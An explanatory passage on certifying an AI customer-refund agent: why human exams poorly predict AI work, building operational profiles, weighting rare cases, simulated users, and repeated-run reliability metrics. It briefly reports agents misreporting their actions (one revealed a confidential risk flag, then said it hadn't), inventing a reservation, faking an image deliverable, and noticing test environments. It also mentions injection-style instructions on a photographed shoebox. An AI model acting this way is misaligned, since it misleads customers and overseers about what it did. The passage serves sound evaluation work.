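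So exam scores modestly predict later performance. But everyone in these studies had already been through medical school and years of supervised training. The studies measure what an exam adds to that background, which an AI agent doesn't have.

### Why a model's score may mean something else

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a human test is an instrument calibrated on a particular population. They write the relation between a question and the ability behind it roughly like this:

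result on question i = aᵢ + bᵢ × ability + noise

The number aᵢ sets the baseline for the question, and the loading, bᵢ, is how much the result improves with ability. Suppose good clerks answer the question about discounted bundles correctly 90% of the time and poor clerks 40% of the time, so the loading is high. If an examiner thought a clerk equally likely to be good or poor, a right answer would raise the chance that the clerk was good from 50% to 69%. Now suppose language models answer it correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the agents built on them can carry out a refund properly. The loading is then zero, so a right answer should leave the examiner's estimate at 50%, even though it earns the same mark.

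The condition that would rule this out is called measurement invariance. It requires that among candidates with the same ability, the pattern of answers doesn't depend on the group a candidate belongs to. In symbols:

F(X | ability = y, group) = F(X | ability = y)

where X stands for the answers and F for their probability distribution. Sühr and colleagues point out that without this condition, comparing the scores of two groups is unjustified, and that researchers can test for it by estimating the loadings separately in each group.

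Their own demonstration uses a personality questionnaire. Such questionnaires often contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and score the second one in reverse. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets a 4 for the first and a 2 for the second. Its average of 3 is close to the human average on many traits, even though it gave the same answer every time. Personality is probably a harder case than knowledge of a returns policy, because it is doubtful whether a model has a personality at all, whereas it clearly either knows the policy or doesn't. The demonstration shows that a model can get a normal-looking score in an abnormal way, but not that this happens with every professional exam.

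Contamination is the easiest objection to human exams to fix. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which may include the exam's questions and answers. Suppose 30% of the clerks' exam has leaked on to the web and the model has memorised those answers, but it can answer only 60% of the other questions. Its score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%, which is a pass, though on entirely new questions it would score 60% and fail. Leaks help human candidates too, but a person reads far less of the web than a model is trained on. A certifier can write new questions and keep them private, or change the dates and prices in old ones and see how far the score falls.

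A harder problem is that examiners leave out whatever they can take for granted in a person. Alaa and colleagues describe professional exams as proxies for human readiness, refined over decades of watching human candidates. Someone who has learned enough law to pass the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, also knows that the cases in a legal brief have to exist, so bar examiners had little reason to test for it. Sühr and colleagues cite three lawyers whom a US district judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI, and call the wider danger "false certification". The refund exam has similar gaps. It doesn't test whether the candidate will obey an instruction that a customer has written on a photographed shoebox, or will tell a customer that the money is on its way without having sent it.

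### An exam question and ten patients

Alaa and colleagues put the link between exam and work to a direct test. They took MedQA, a widely used set of questions from the USMLE, and matched each question to ten real cases at a large academic hospital in which the doctor's notes contained the same diagnosis or drug as the right answer. Then they gave seven language models both the questions and the cases. They also calculated how often a model got a real case right, given that it had answered the matching question correctly:

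| Model | Exam questions right | Hospital cases right | Hospital cases right, if the matching question was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Models that answered an exam question correctly were only 1 to 14 percentage points more likely to get the matching cases right. If the exam were a perfect predictor, the last column would be close to 100%. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between exam and hospital results modest, which seems to overstate it, since the correlation across the seven models in the table is about zero (−0.06).

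Some of the gap has ordinary causes. The exam is multiple choice, unlike hospital work, and all the models did worse as the number of choices grew. The exam's case descriptions contain only what a candidate needs, while real notes are full of irrelevant detail. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, so its 28% is hard to interpret. The models are also old. Google's Med-Gemini reached 91.1% on MedQA in 2024, and newer models would surely do better on the hospital cases too. Results from seven outdated models can't establish how well exams predict the work of current ones, but they show that nobody should assume the relationship between people's exam scores and their work also holds for models.

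Tests written specially for AI also have validity problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The benchmarks came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About 12% took all their tasks from easily available data, and another 27% took some. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

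The review also found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. Besides risking contamination, this reuse carries over choices that made sense only for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, which uses numbers that are easy to work with. Success on those questions is poor evidence of success with awkward numbers. A refund exam in which every bundle costs $100 would have the same defect.

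### Exam scores and paid work

The best-known exam result for a language model is still GPT-4's on the bar exam. In March 2023, OpenAI reported a score of about 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test takers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that this percentile came from a February sitting, where many candidates are repeating the exam after failing it in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers. Among those who passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and only the 15th on the essays. He also criticised how the essays were graded. Even so, an average result among people who became lawyers is remarkable for software, and it would be fair to expect such software to be useful at paid work.

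The Remote Labor Index measures whether agents can do paid work, using freelance projects that clients commissioned. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes 2026 tests in which the agent gets the client's brief and files, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours. Human judges then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they find the agent's work at least as good.

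When the index came out in October 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4's bar exam, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's Fable 5 model reached 15.8% in 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026. The other models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. Models could already pass professional exams before this rise, so a pass would not have distinguished an agent that completed one project in 40 from an agent that completed two in five.

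Using tools, Fable 5.2 also answered 74.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. This exam was written for AI and its subjects differ from those of the freelance projects, so the gap between 74.2% and 41.3% doesn't measure how badly exams predict work. Still, other tests of professional work gave similar results to the freelance projects. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which despite its name consists of long professional tasks, the best agent passed 45.9% of 122 public tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its own employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of general capabilities.

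A grader who looks only at exam answers can miss faults in how the agent produced them. In one freelance project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture should have been based on was malformed. A grader looking only at the picture could easily have accepted it.

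In the index, agents also did no worse on projects that took the human professionals longer. Current models finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, yet can't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music. The judges in the Angoff method judge difficulty by what people find hard, so a pass mark of 64% has no particular meaning for an agent.

Matching a professional on an entire animation or building design is much harder than applying a returns policy, and an agent that fails at the first may be excellent at the second. The 41.3% figure therefore doesn't predict how well an agent will handle refunds, which is a reason to test it on them.

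### What an exam is still good for

Defenders of exams can reply that an exam was never meant to prove competence, only to screen out the unfit. An agent that can't work out whether an order is within the return period has no business making payments. This is right as far as it goes, but how much a screen achieves depends on how many unfit candidates fail it. Imagine 100 clerks and 100 agents, with 40 fit for the job in each group, and an exam that 99% of the fit candidates pass:

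| | Unfit candidates who pass | Fit among those who pass | Unfit among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20% | 77% | 99% |
| Agents | 90% | 42% | 94% |

The figures are invented, but they show how a fail can still be informative when a pass no longer is. Among all the agents, 40% are fit, compared with 42% of those that pass. The exam is cheap to run, though, and a fail is still a good reason to reject an agent, particularly if the supplier has used a small model to save money.

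A failing score can also be misleading. In the hospital experiment, a pass mark of 55% would have rejected both Orpomed, which did worst on real cases, and Llama 3, which did best. Before rejecting an agent, the certifier should check that it failed because it did not know the subject, not because of the answer format, and that the job requires what the failed questions tested.

Another reply is that exams let us compare agents with people on the same scale, but the result depends on which people are chosen. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam fell from 90 to 48 when it was compared with a different group. Sühr and colleagues add that a comparison on one task may not hold on another. The Remote Labor Index compares agents with people on the work itself. Testing whether the agent matches clerks on real refund requests does the same, so the exam is unnecessary for this comparison.

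Exams are more reliable for comparing models with each other. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably, and cite studies in which researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests from scratch and the models' scores changed but their order did not. They warn that this stability depends on the models having similar training data, and the order in the hospital experiment was very unstable. A supplier could still reasonably use an exam to compare two versions of its own agent. If the score on the returns policy drops from 96% to 81% after an update, something has probably gone wrong, whatever the score means in absolute terms.

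A certifier could in principle establish an exam's predictive validity for agents, as researchers have for doctors. It would give the refund exam to many agents, match each question to past requests that depend on the same rule, and check whether the exam scores predict the results on those requests. But it would have difficulty finding enough independent candidates. The Pennsylvania study had 1,744 doctors, each with their own education. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few originals, so they may share the same strengths and gaps. Suppliers would also probably have moved on to newer models by the time the study was finished. Proposals to make medical AI pass doctors' exams face the same difficulty.

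The work done to prepare the clerks' exam carries over best to agents. The job analysis and the blueprint list what the job involves, and the questions cover situations that experienced people consider tricky. The certifier can turn these situations into tasks. For example, the question "What if the bank has already reversed the payment?" can become a test conversation in which a simulated bank has reversed the payment and an impatient customer asks for the money again. The agent passes if it explains the situation and the payment record shows no second refund.

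## Choosing test cases across users, situations and rare events

The clerks' exam supplies tricky situations but doesn't show how often they occur. A bank reversal may occur in one refund request in 50 or one in 50,000. The certificate's limits apply to the failure rate over real requests, so the certifier needs the agent's operational profile before writing test conversations.

### Building an operational profile

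The certifier first has to choose a unit to count. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which sets out a method for judging the reliability of several agents working together, uses the demand, meaning one complete input to the system. For the refund agent, a demand is a whole case, from the customer's first message until the agent pays, refuses or hands over to staff. The certifier then sorts cases into groups that don't overlap, using features that predict difficulty. For example, whether the customer paid with a gift card may matter a lot, while the colour of the boots is irrelevant.

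The shop's logs are the best source for the size of each group. If the certifier draws 200 past cases at random and four involve a bank reversal, the estimate is 2%, but the true share could easily be from 0.5% to 5%. If 120 out of 6,000 cases involve one, the estimate is still 2%, but the range narrows to about 1.7% to 2.4%. The method in *More Agents, More Reliable?* includes this uncertainty in the final claim, so a shop with a short log gets a less precise claim.

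Logs may also contain few cases from important groups, and the feedback they record may be selective, according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). The shop's logs also show how customers write to clerks, and people may write differently to software. A three-week pilot could fill this gap, with the agent proposing a decision in every case and a clerk approving each payment. It might show that customers send an agent shorter messages, or that some try telling it that head office has approved all refunds.

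Some events are too rare to appear in the logs or the pilot. For example, the payment provider's engineers may know that their system occasionally makes a payment without confirming it. The certifier can ask them how often this happens, preferably as a range rather than a single number. If they say between one request in 5,000 and one in 500, the certifier can check whether the agent would pass at both rates.

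Evaluators without logs sometimes use whatever test sets exist. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the sizes of public test sets as a stand-in for real use, and acknowledges that estimating real profiles needs separate work. In its evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Its overall score would be about 84% if four-fifths of real questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, but about 62% if those shares were reversed.

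An invented profile for the refund agent might look like this:

| Users | Share | Requests | Share | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, complete message | 62% | Unwanted item | 58% | Everything works | 97% |
| Short or vague message | 25% | Damaged or wrong item | 27% | Order database times out | 2% |
| Angry or impatient | 9% | Missing parcel | 11% | Delivery date is missing | 0.9% |
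| English that is hard to follow | 3.5% | Gift card or discounted bundle | 3.5% | Payment goes through without confirmation | 0.1% |
| Trying to cheat | 0.5% | Bank has already reversed the payment | 0.5% | | |

The certifier has to count important combinations in the logs directly, because multiplying these shares can give the wrong number. Multiplying 0.5% by 11% gives an estimate that cheats who claim a parcel is missing make up 0.055% of requests, or about 16 of the 30,000 a month. But if half of all cheats make that claim, there will be 75.

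A random sample of 1,000 requests from this profile would contain about five bank reversals and one unconfirmed payment, too few to learn much about either. In a stratified sample, the certifier decides in advance how many cases to take from each group. It can take a larger share of the small groups and correct for this when combining the results, as long as it chooses at random within each group. If it picks the most interesting gift-card cases, the result no longer represents gift-card cases in general.

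Stratifying by difficulty can also reduce the number of questions needed for repeated testing. For an agent already in use, *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions spread across levels of difficulty. It recommends periodically running the full set to measure the error in the subset's estimate.

### Testing combinations

The table has 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations of user, request and tool condition. If the certifier adds four kinds of photograph (none, clear, blurred, or with instructions written on it), four payment methods and three ranges of order value, the number rises to 4,800. Ten conversations for each combination would make 48,000, and these still wouldn't include customers who change their minds halfway through.

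Software testers deal with this by covering all combinations of a few conditions at a time. The set of cases that achieves this is called a covering array. In pairwise testing, every value of every factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. A small example has three factors with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Four cases are enough to cover all the pairs:

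| Case | Customer | Paid with | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Credit card | Confirms |
| 2 | Calm | Gift card | Doesn't confirm |
| 3 | Impatient | Credit card | Doesn't confirm |
| 4 | Impatient | Gift card | Confirms |

For the 4,800 combinations, 25 well-chosen cases cover every pair. Covering every combination of three conditions takes between 100 and 125.

This approach assumes that most failures come from interactions among a few conditions, according to *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems. Suppose the refund agent pays twice only when an impatient customer asks again about a gift-card refund that the payment system hasn't confirmed. The four cases above include every pair of these conditions but never all three together. In the larger example, 25 cases can cover at most 25 of the 100 combinations of user, request and tool condition.

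Pairwise testing is still a good way to find faults with few test cases, particularly in a new configuration. But the share of cases that fail doesn't estimate a failure rate, because a balanced set overrepresents rare conditions. Five of the 25 cases in such a set (20%) involve cheats, compared with 0.5% in the profile. A single pass is also weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software, because the agent may fail the same case on the next attempt.

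### Representative, adversarial and rare cases

To estimate a failure rate, the certifier needs representative cases, drawn at random from the profile or weighted to match it. OpenAI has tested how well this works for its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new replies, then compared these predicted rates with the real ones after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

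Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for one kind of misbehaviour, the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that the old rates would continue, although they did better where the rates changed considerably. A certifier could replay the shop's old conversations in the same way, but only one reply at a time, because if the agent asks for a photograph where the clerk paid at once, the customer's next message in the log no longer fits.

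Adversarial tests are designed to make the agent fail. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which the supplier can fix, but failed attacks prove much less because another attacker may be more skilful or patient.

Suppose testers try 200 attacks on the refund agent and 30 succeed. The agent's adversarial pass rate is 85%, but that doesn't mean it fails 15% of the time in use, because most customers aren't attacking it. The certifier also can't multiply 15% by the 0.5% of customers who cheat, because most cheats may only tell simple lies about parcels, which the testers didn't try, or may all copy one attack that works. The 15% depends on which attacks the testers chose, and a more skilful team would have got a different figure from the same agent.

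OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from difficult conversations separately from forecasts based on ordinary ones. The difficult conversations are built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent average use. One of the forecasts is that about 8.6 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. Difficult conversations are also unreliable for predicting whether a problem will grow or shrink. Williams and colleagues found that when the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, such tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replayed ordinary conversations.

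Rare but severe events need their own tests. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend testing representative conditions first and then concentrating on those where failures are more likely or more severe. Random testing may rarely reach these conditions. If about one request in 1,000 leads to an unconfirmed payment, the certifier would need about 500,000 random requests to see 500 such cases, but it can create 500 by making a simulated payment system withhold its confirmation. If the agent pays a second time in 15 of them, its failure rate is 3% when confirmation is missing. To estimate how often customers will be paid twice, the certifier also needs to know how often the real payment system fails to confirm.

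### Weighting rare cases

Importance weighting combines these results into one failure rate. Each test case gets a weight:

weight = group's share of real requests ÷ group's share of test cases

Suppose the certifier runs 2,000 test conversations and uses half of them for gift cards, bundles and bank reversals:

| Group | Share of real requests | Test cases | Wrong decisions | Weight | Weighted wrong decisions |
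|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 96% | 1,000 | 2 | 1.92 | 3.84 |
| Gift cards and bundles | 3.5% | 500 | 10 | 0.14 | 1.40 |
| Bank reversals | 0.5% | 500 | 60 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| Total | 100% | 2,000 | 72 | | 6.44 |

The agent made 72 wrong decisions in 2,000 cases, or 3.6%, but the estimate for real use is 6.44 ÷ 2,000 = 0.32%. This is below the claim's limit of 0.5%, though the certifier still has to calculate the upper confidence bound. The certifier also learns that the agent gets 12% of bank reversals wrong. In a plain random sample of 2,000, the certifier would have seen about ten reversals and perhaps one mistake among them.

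The weights also show where more testing would help. One extra mistake in an ordinary request raises the estimate by almost 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.001 points for one in a bank reversal. A certifier that spends nearly all its budget on rare cases will therefore have a poor estimate of the overall rate, even if it learns a lot about those cases.

A weighted estimate is accurate only if the profile matches the requests the agent actually receives. If bank reversals rose from 0.5% to 2% of requests, perhaps because customers heard that reversals get faster results, the estimated failure rate would reach the limit of 0.5% even though the agent had not changed. The 200 attacks cannot be sensibly weighted, because nobody knows how often real customers will try each of them.

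### Simulated customers and tools

A test with thousands of conversations needs someone to play the customer in each one. Certifiers can hire people to do this, but most developers give another language model a description of the customer and the problem and have it write the customer's messages. Two studies have compared such simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent looks up and changes orders or bookings.

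In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. A certifier relying on the simulator that produced the highest success rate would have put the agent's failure rate at 22% instead of 36%. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and to complain less than people did. On a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

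Instructing a simulator to be more realistic may not help. Zhou and colleagues added their findings to one simulator's instructions and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks by how often an agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The first result is partly an effect of the selection, since a success rate of zero can only rise, but this doesn't explain the second.

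Averages also hid differences between groups of customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively. Differences between participants from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not statistically significant. The agent was GPT-4o, so the success rates are out of date, but a shop with many older customers would still have good reason to test its agent with them separately.

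In both studies, people played assigned roles instead of pursuing their own refunds, so even the human results are approximate. Zhou and colleagues suggest running most tests with simulators and repeating a smaller set with people, including easy and hard tasks from each area. If the agent does clearly worse with people, the certifier shouldn't use the simulated failure rate in the certificate.

The certifier also has to simulate the tools, so that tests don't pay out real money. It can give the agent a copy of the order database with invented customers, and a payment system that records refunds without making them. It can then deliberately cause the faults in the profile, such as a timeout or a missing delivery date. The simulated payment system must also store what the agent has done. If it doesn't store the first refund, the certifier can't see whether the agent noticed that it had already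 paid.

### What Singapore and South Korea found

Government institutes have had the same difficulties. In July 2025, an international network of AI safety institutes and similar offices published a joint test of agents, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists it as the network's third joint exercise and the latest published. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language, so a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks. Results varied so much between kinds of risk that Seah and colleagues considered a separate pass rate for each kind more meaningful than an overall one.

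Some agents in that exercise noticed that they were in a simulation. According to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the test data had included phone numbers such as 123-45678-9 and addresses such as bob@example.com. Singapore and South Korea therefore built more realistic tests of whether agents leak private data during routine work, such as handling refunds. Each country's institute built its own test environment, and both ran the same 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models. The best model was fully correct and safe in 39.4% of Singapore's runs and 8.2% of South Korea's.

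The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their set-ups and the software around the models. They revised the tests and ran 12 scenarios with a new selection of models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. On the six scenarios Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore and 35.0% in South Korea. One difference between the set-ups was that South Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the simulated customer anything, whereas in Singapore the agent and the customer took turns automatically. Two competent certifiers could therefore give the same agent different results, so a certificate that reports a failure rate should also describe the test environment.

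In the refund scenario, the shop had secretly flagged a customer as a risk, and the agent was supposed to pass the case to a supervisor without mentioning the flag. In one run, the agent noted that it must not reveal the flag, told the customer about it anyway and then reported that it hadn't. A test that checked only whether the agent had recognised the rule would have missed this failure.

Agents could also seem safe because they hadn't got far enough in a task to do harm, just as an agent that never sends an email can't leak a password in it. The institutes therefore counted the safety checks that didn't apply because the agent hadn't reached the relevant step. For the weakest model in South Korea's first round, 82% of the checks didn't apply for this reason. For the same reason, when testing whether the refund agent pays strangers, the certifier should count only conversations in which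 the agent reached a payment decision.

The simulated customers also made mistakes. In about 5% of Singapore's runs in the second round, the model playing the customer started acting as an assistant and offered to help the agent. In a flight-booking test, another simulated customer invented a confirmation number for a booking that the agent couldn't verify. Baek and colleagues reduced such errors by giving the simulated customer more information about its situation. Realistic data helped too, but when the booking site failed to open in one run, the agent decided it was in a test environment and made up a reservation.

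### Situations nobody listed

A certifier that writes its test cases from a profile can only test situations that somebody put in the profile. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how much is missing:

share of requests of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ requests examined

If many types of case have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet. Suppose the certifier sorts 6,000 logged cases into detailed types, such as "bundle paid for partly with a gift card", and finds 48 types with a single case each. About 0.8% of future requests should then be of a type not on the list. If the agent got a quarter of those wrong, its estimated failure rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points, from the weighted estimate of 0.32% to about 0.52%, which is over the limit.

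The result depends on how finely the certifier sorts the cases, since broad types leave few that occur only once. It also assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the log. To check this, the certifier can list the types found in the September and October cases, then measure what share of November's cases fit none of them. The certifier can avoid part of the problem by testing on fresh requests instead of cases written from the list, because unlisted types then appear as often as they do in real use.

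Neither method helps much with very rare events. A log of 6,000 requests has an 89% chance of containing no example of a situation that occurs once in 50,000, yet an agent handling 30,000 requests a month would meet that situation about seven times a year. Even with OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues estimated that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its frequency was at least about 0.003%. Misbehaviour at that frequency would occur almost once a month in the refund agent.

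For dangers that don't appear in the logs, the certifier can estimate how many have been missed by comparing lists from two teams that work separately. Suppose the shop's fraud staff think of 40 ways to cheat the agent, outside testers think of 30, and 24 are on both lists. If the teams' ideas are independent, the total is about 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. The combined lists contain 46, so both teams missed about four. In practice the total is probably higher, because people who have read the same fraud reports think of the same tricks and overlook the same ones.

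These estimates don't cover scams that nobody has invented yet. But the certifier can write requests that fit no rule in the returns policy and check whether the agent passes them to staff.

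## Running the tests and scoring the results

The refund agent may handle a bank reversal correctly today and get the same case wrong tomorrow. If the certifier runs each test case once and counts the failures, as an examiner marks a clerk's exam paper, it can't tell an agent that always gets a case right from one that gets it right nine times in ten.

### Repeating each test

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measure how much an agent's score depends on luck. They used 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software. They tested twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of words. Each combination attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's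 best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a supplier runs each version of its agent once and reports that an update raised the score by two points, the improvement may be due to luck alone.

Setting the temperature to zero should in theory remove randomness, but the scores varied about as much as before. Servers handle requests in changing batches and round numbers slightly differently each time, which is enough to change a word. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and went on to take different approaches.

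Two measures summarise repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced with *τ-bench*, is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% chance of success per attempt is practically certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9^8, or about 43%. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it succeeded in fewer than half of all tasks, and its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) was below 25% on the retail tasks.

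*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k where a person can pick the best of several outputs, and pass^k for agents that work without one. Pass^k suits the refund agent, because the shop can't make several payments and then choose the best. Pass@k is still useful for thinking about customers who cheat. If a false story about a missing parcel works 5% of the time, a customer who can start ten fresh conversations has about a 40% chance of getting paid at least once.

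The certifier doesn't know p, so it has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If s of n runs succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the usual estimators are:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(s, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Suppose the agent succeeded in nine of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of these leave out the failed run, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 9 ÷ 45 = 20%. A shortcut, raising the observed success rate to the eighth power, gives 43%. If an agent's true success rate is 90%, the unbiased estimate averages the correct 43% over many ten-run samples, while the shortcut averages about 55%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which describes a benchmark of business tasks with 20 runs each, nevertheless uses the shortcut, because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer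 than k successes. An estimate of zero doesn't mean that the true pass^k is zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about pass@k, where an agent with an estimate of zero may still be able to succeed.

It would be a mistake to put an agent's average success rate into the formula p^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues give these results for two of their combinations:

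| Model | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of attempts on average, and five times in a row on 15.5% of tasks. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, the second figure would have been only 0.5%. The figure is higher because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Similarly, an agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding eight times in a row) anywhere from 43% to 90%. It would be 43% if the agent had the same chance of success on every case, and 90% if it always got nine cases in ten right and always failed the tenth.

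Both of these agents fail 10% of the time, so they would get the same result under the refund certificate, whose limits apply to single attempts. The shop would much prefer the second agent. The shop could find the cases that always fail and pass them to staff, whereas the first agent might refund one customer's boots and refuse the next customer with the same split sole. Repeated runs reveal this difference, but they don't replace new cases, because running 100 cases ten times each still covers only 100 situations.

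### Reliability apart from accuracy

The most thorough attempt so far to measure how agents fail, in addition to how often, is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They looked at aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means that the agent's confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded, and safety means that failures do limited harm. They turned these into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

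| Dimension | What it covers | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Consistency | Actions (two measures) | 1 − average difference between two runs, in the mix of actions or in their order |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on |
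| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests (three measures) | Success rate under the changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
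| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity in tasks where it broke one, with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

If the refund agent approves a valid claim in three of five runs, p is 0.6 and its outcome consistency on that case is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. It scores 1 if it approves the claim every time, but also if it wrongly refuses every time. An agent that decided by tossing a coin should score 0, but with only five runs it would average 0.2, because the share of successes in so few runs is often far from half by chance.

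The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Safety is 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm). Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 general tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of dates and other data, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence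 from 0 to 100 and used a language model to check for broken rules.

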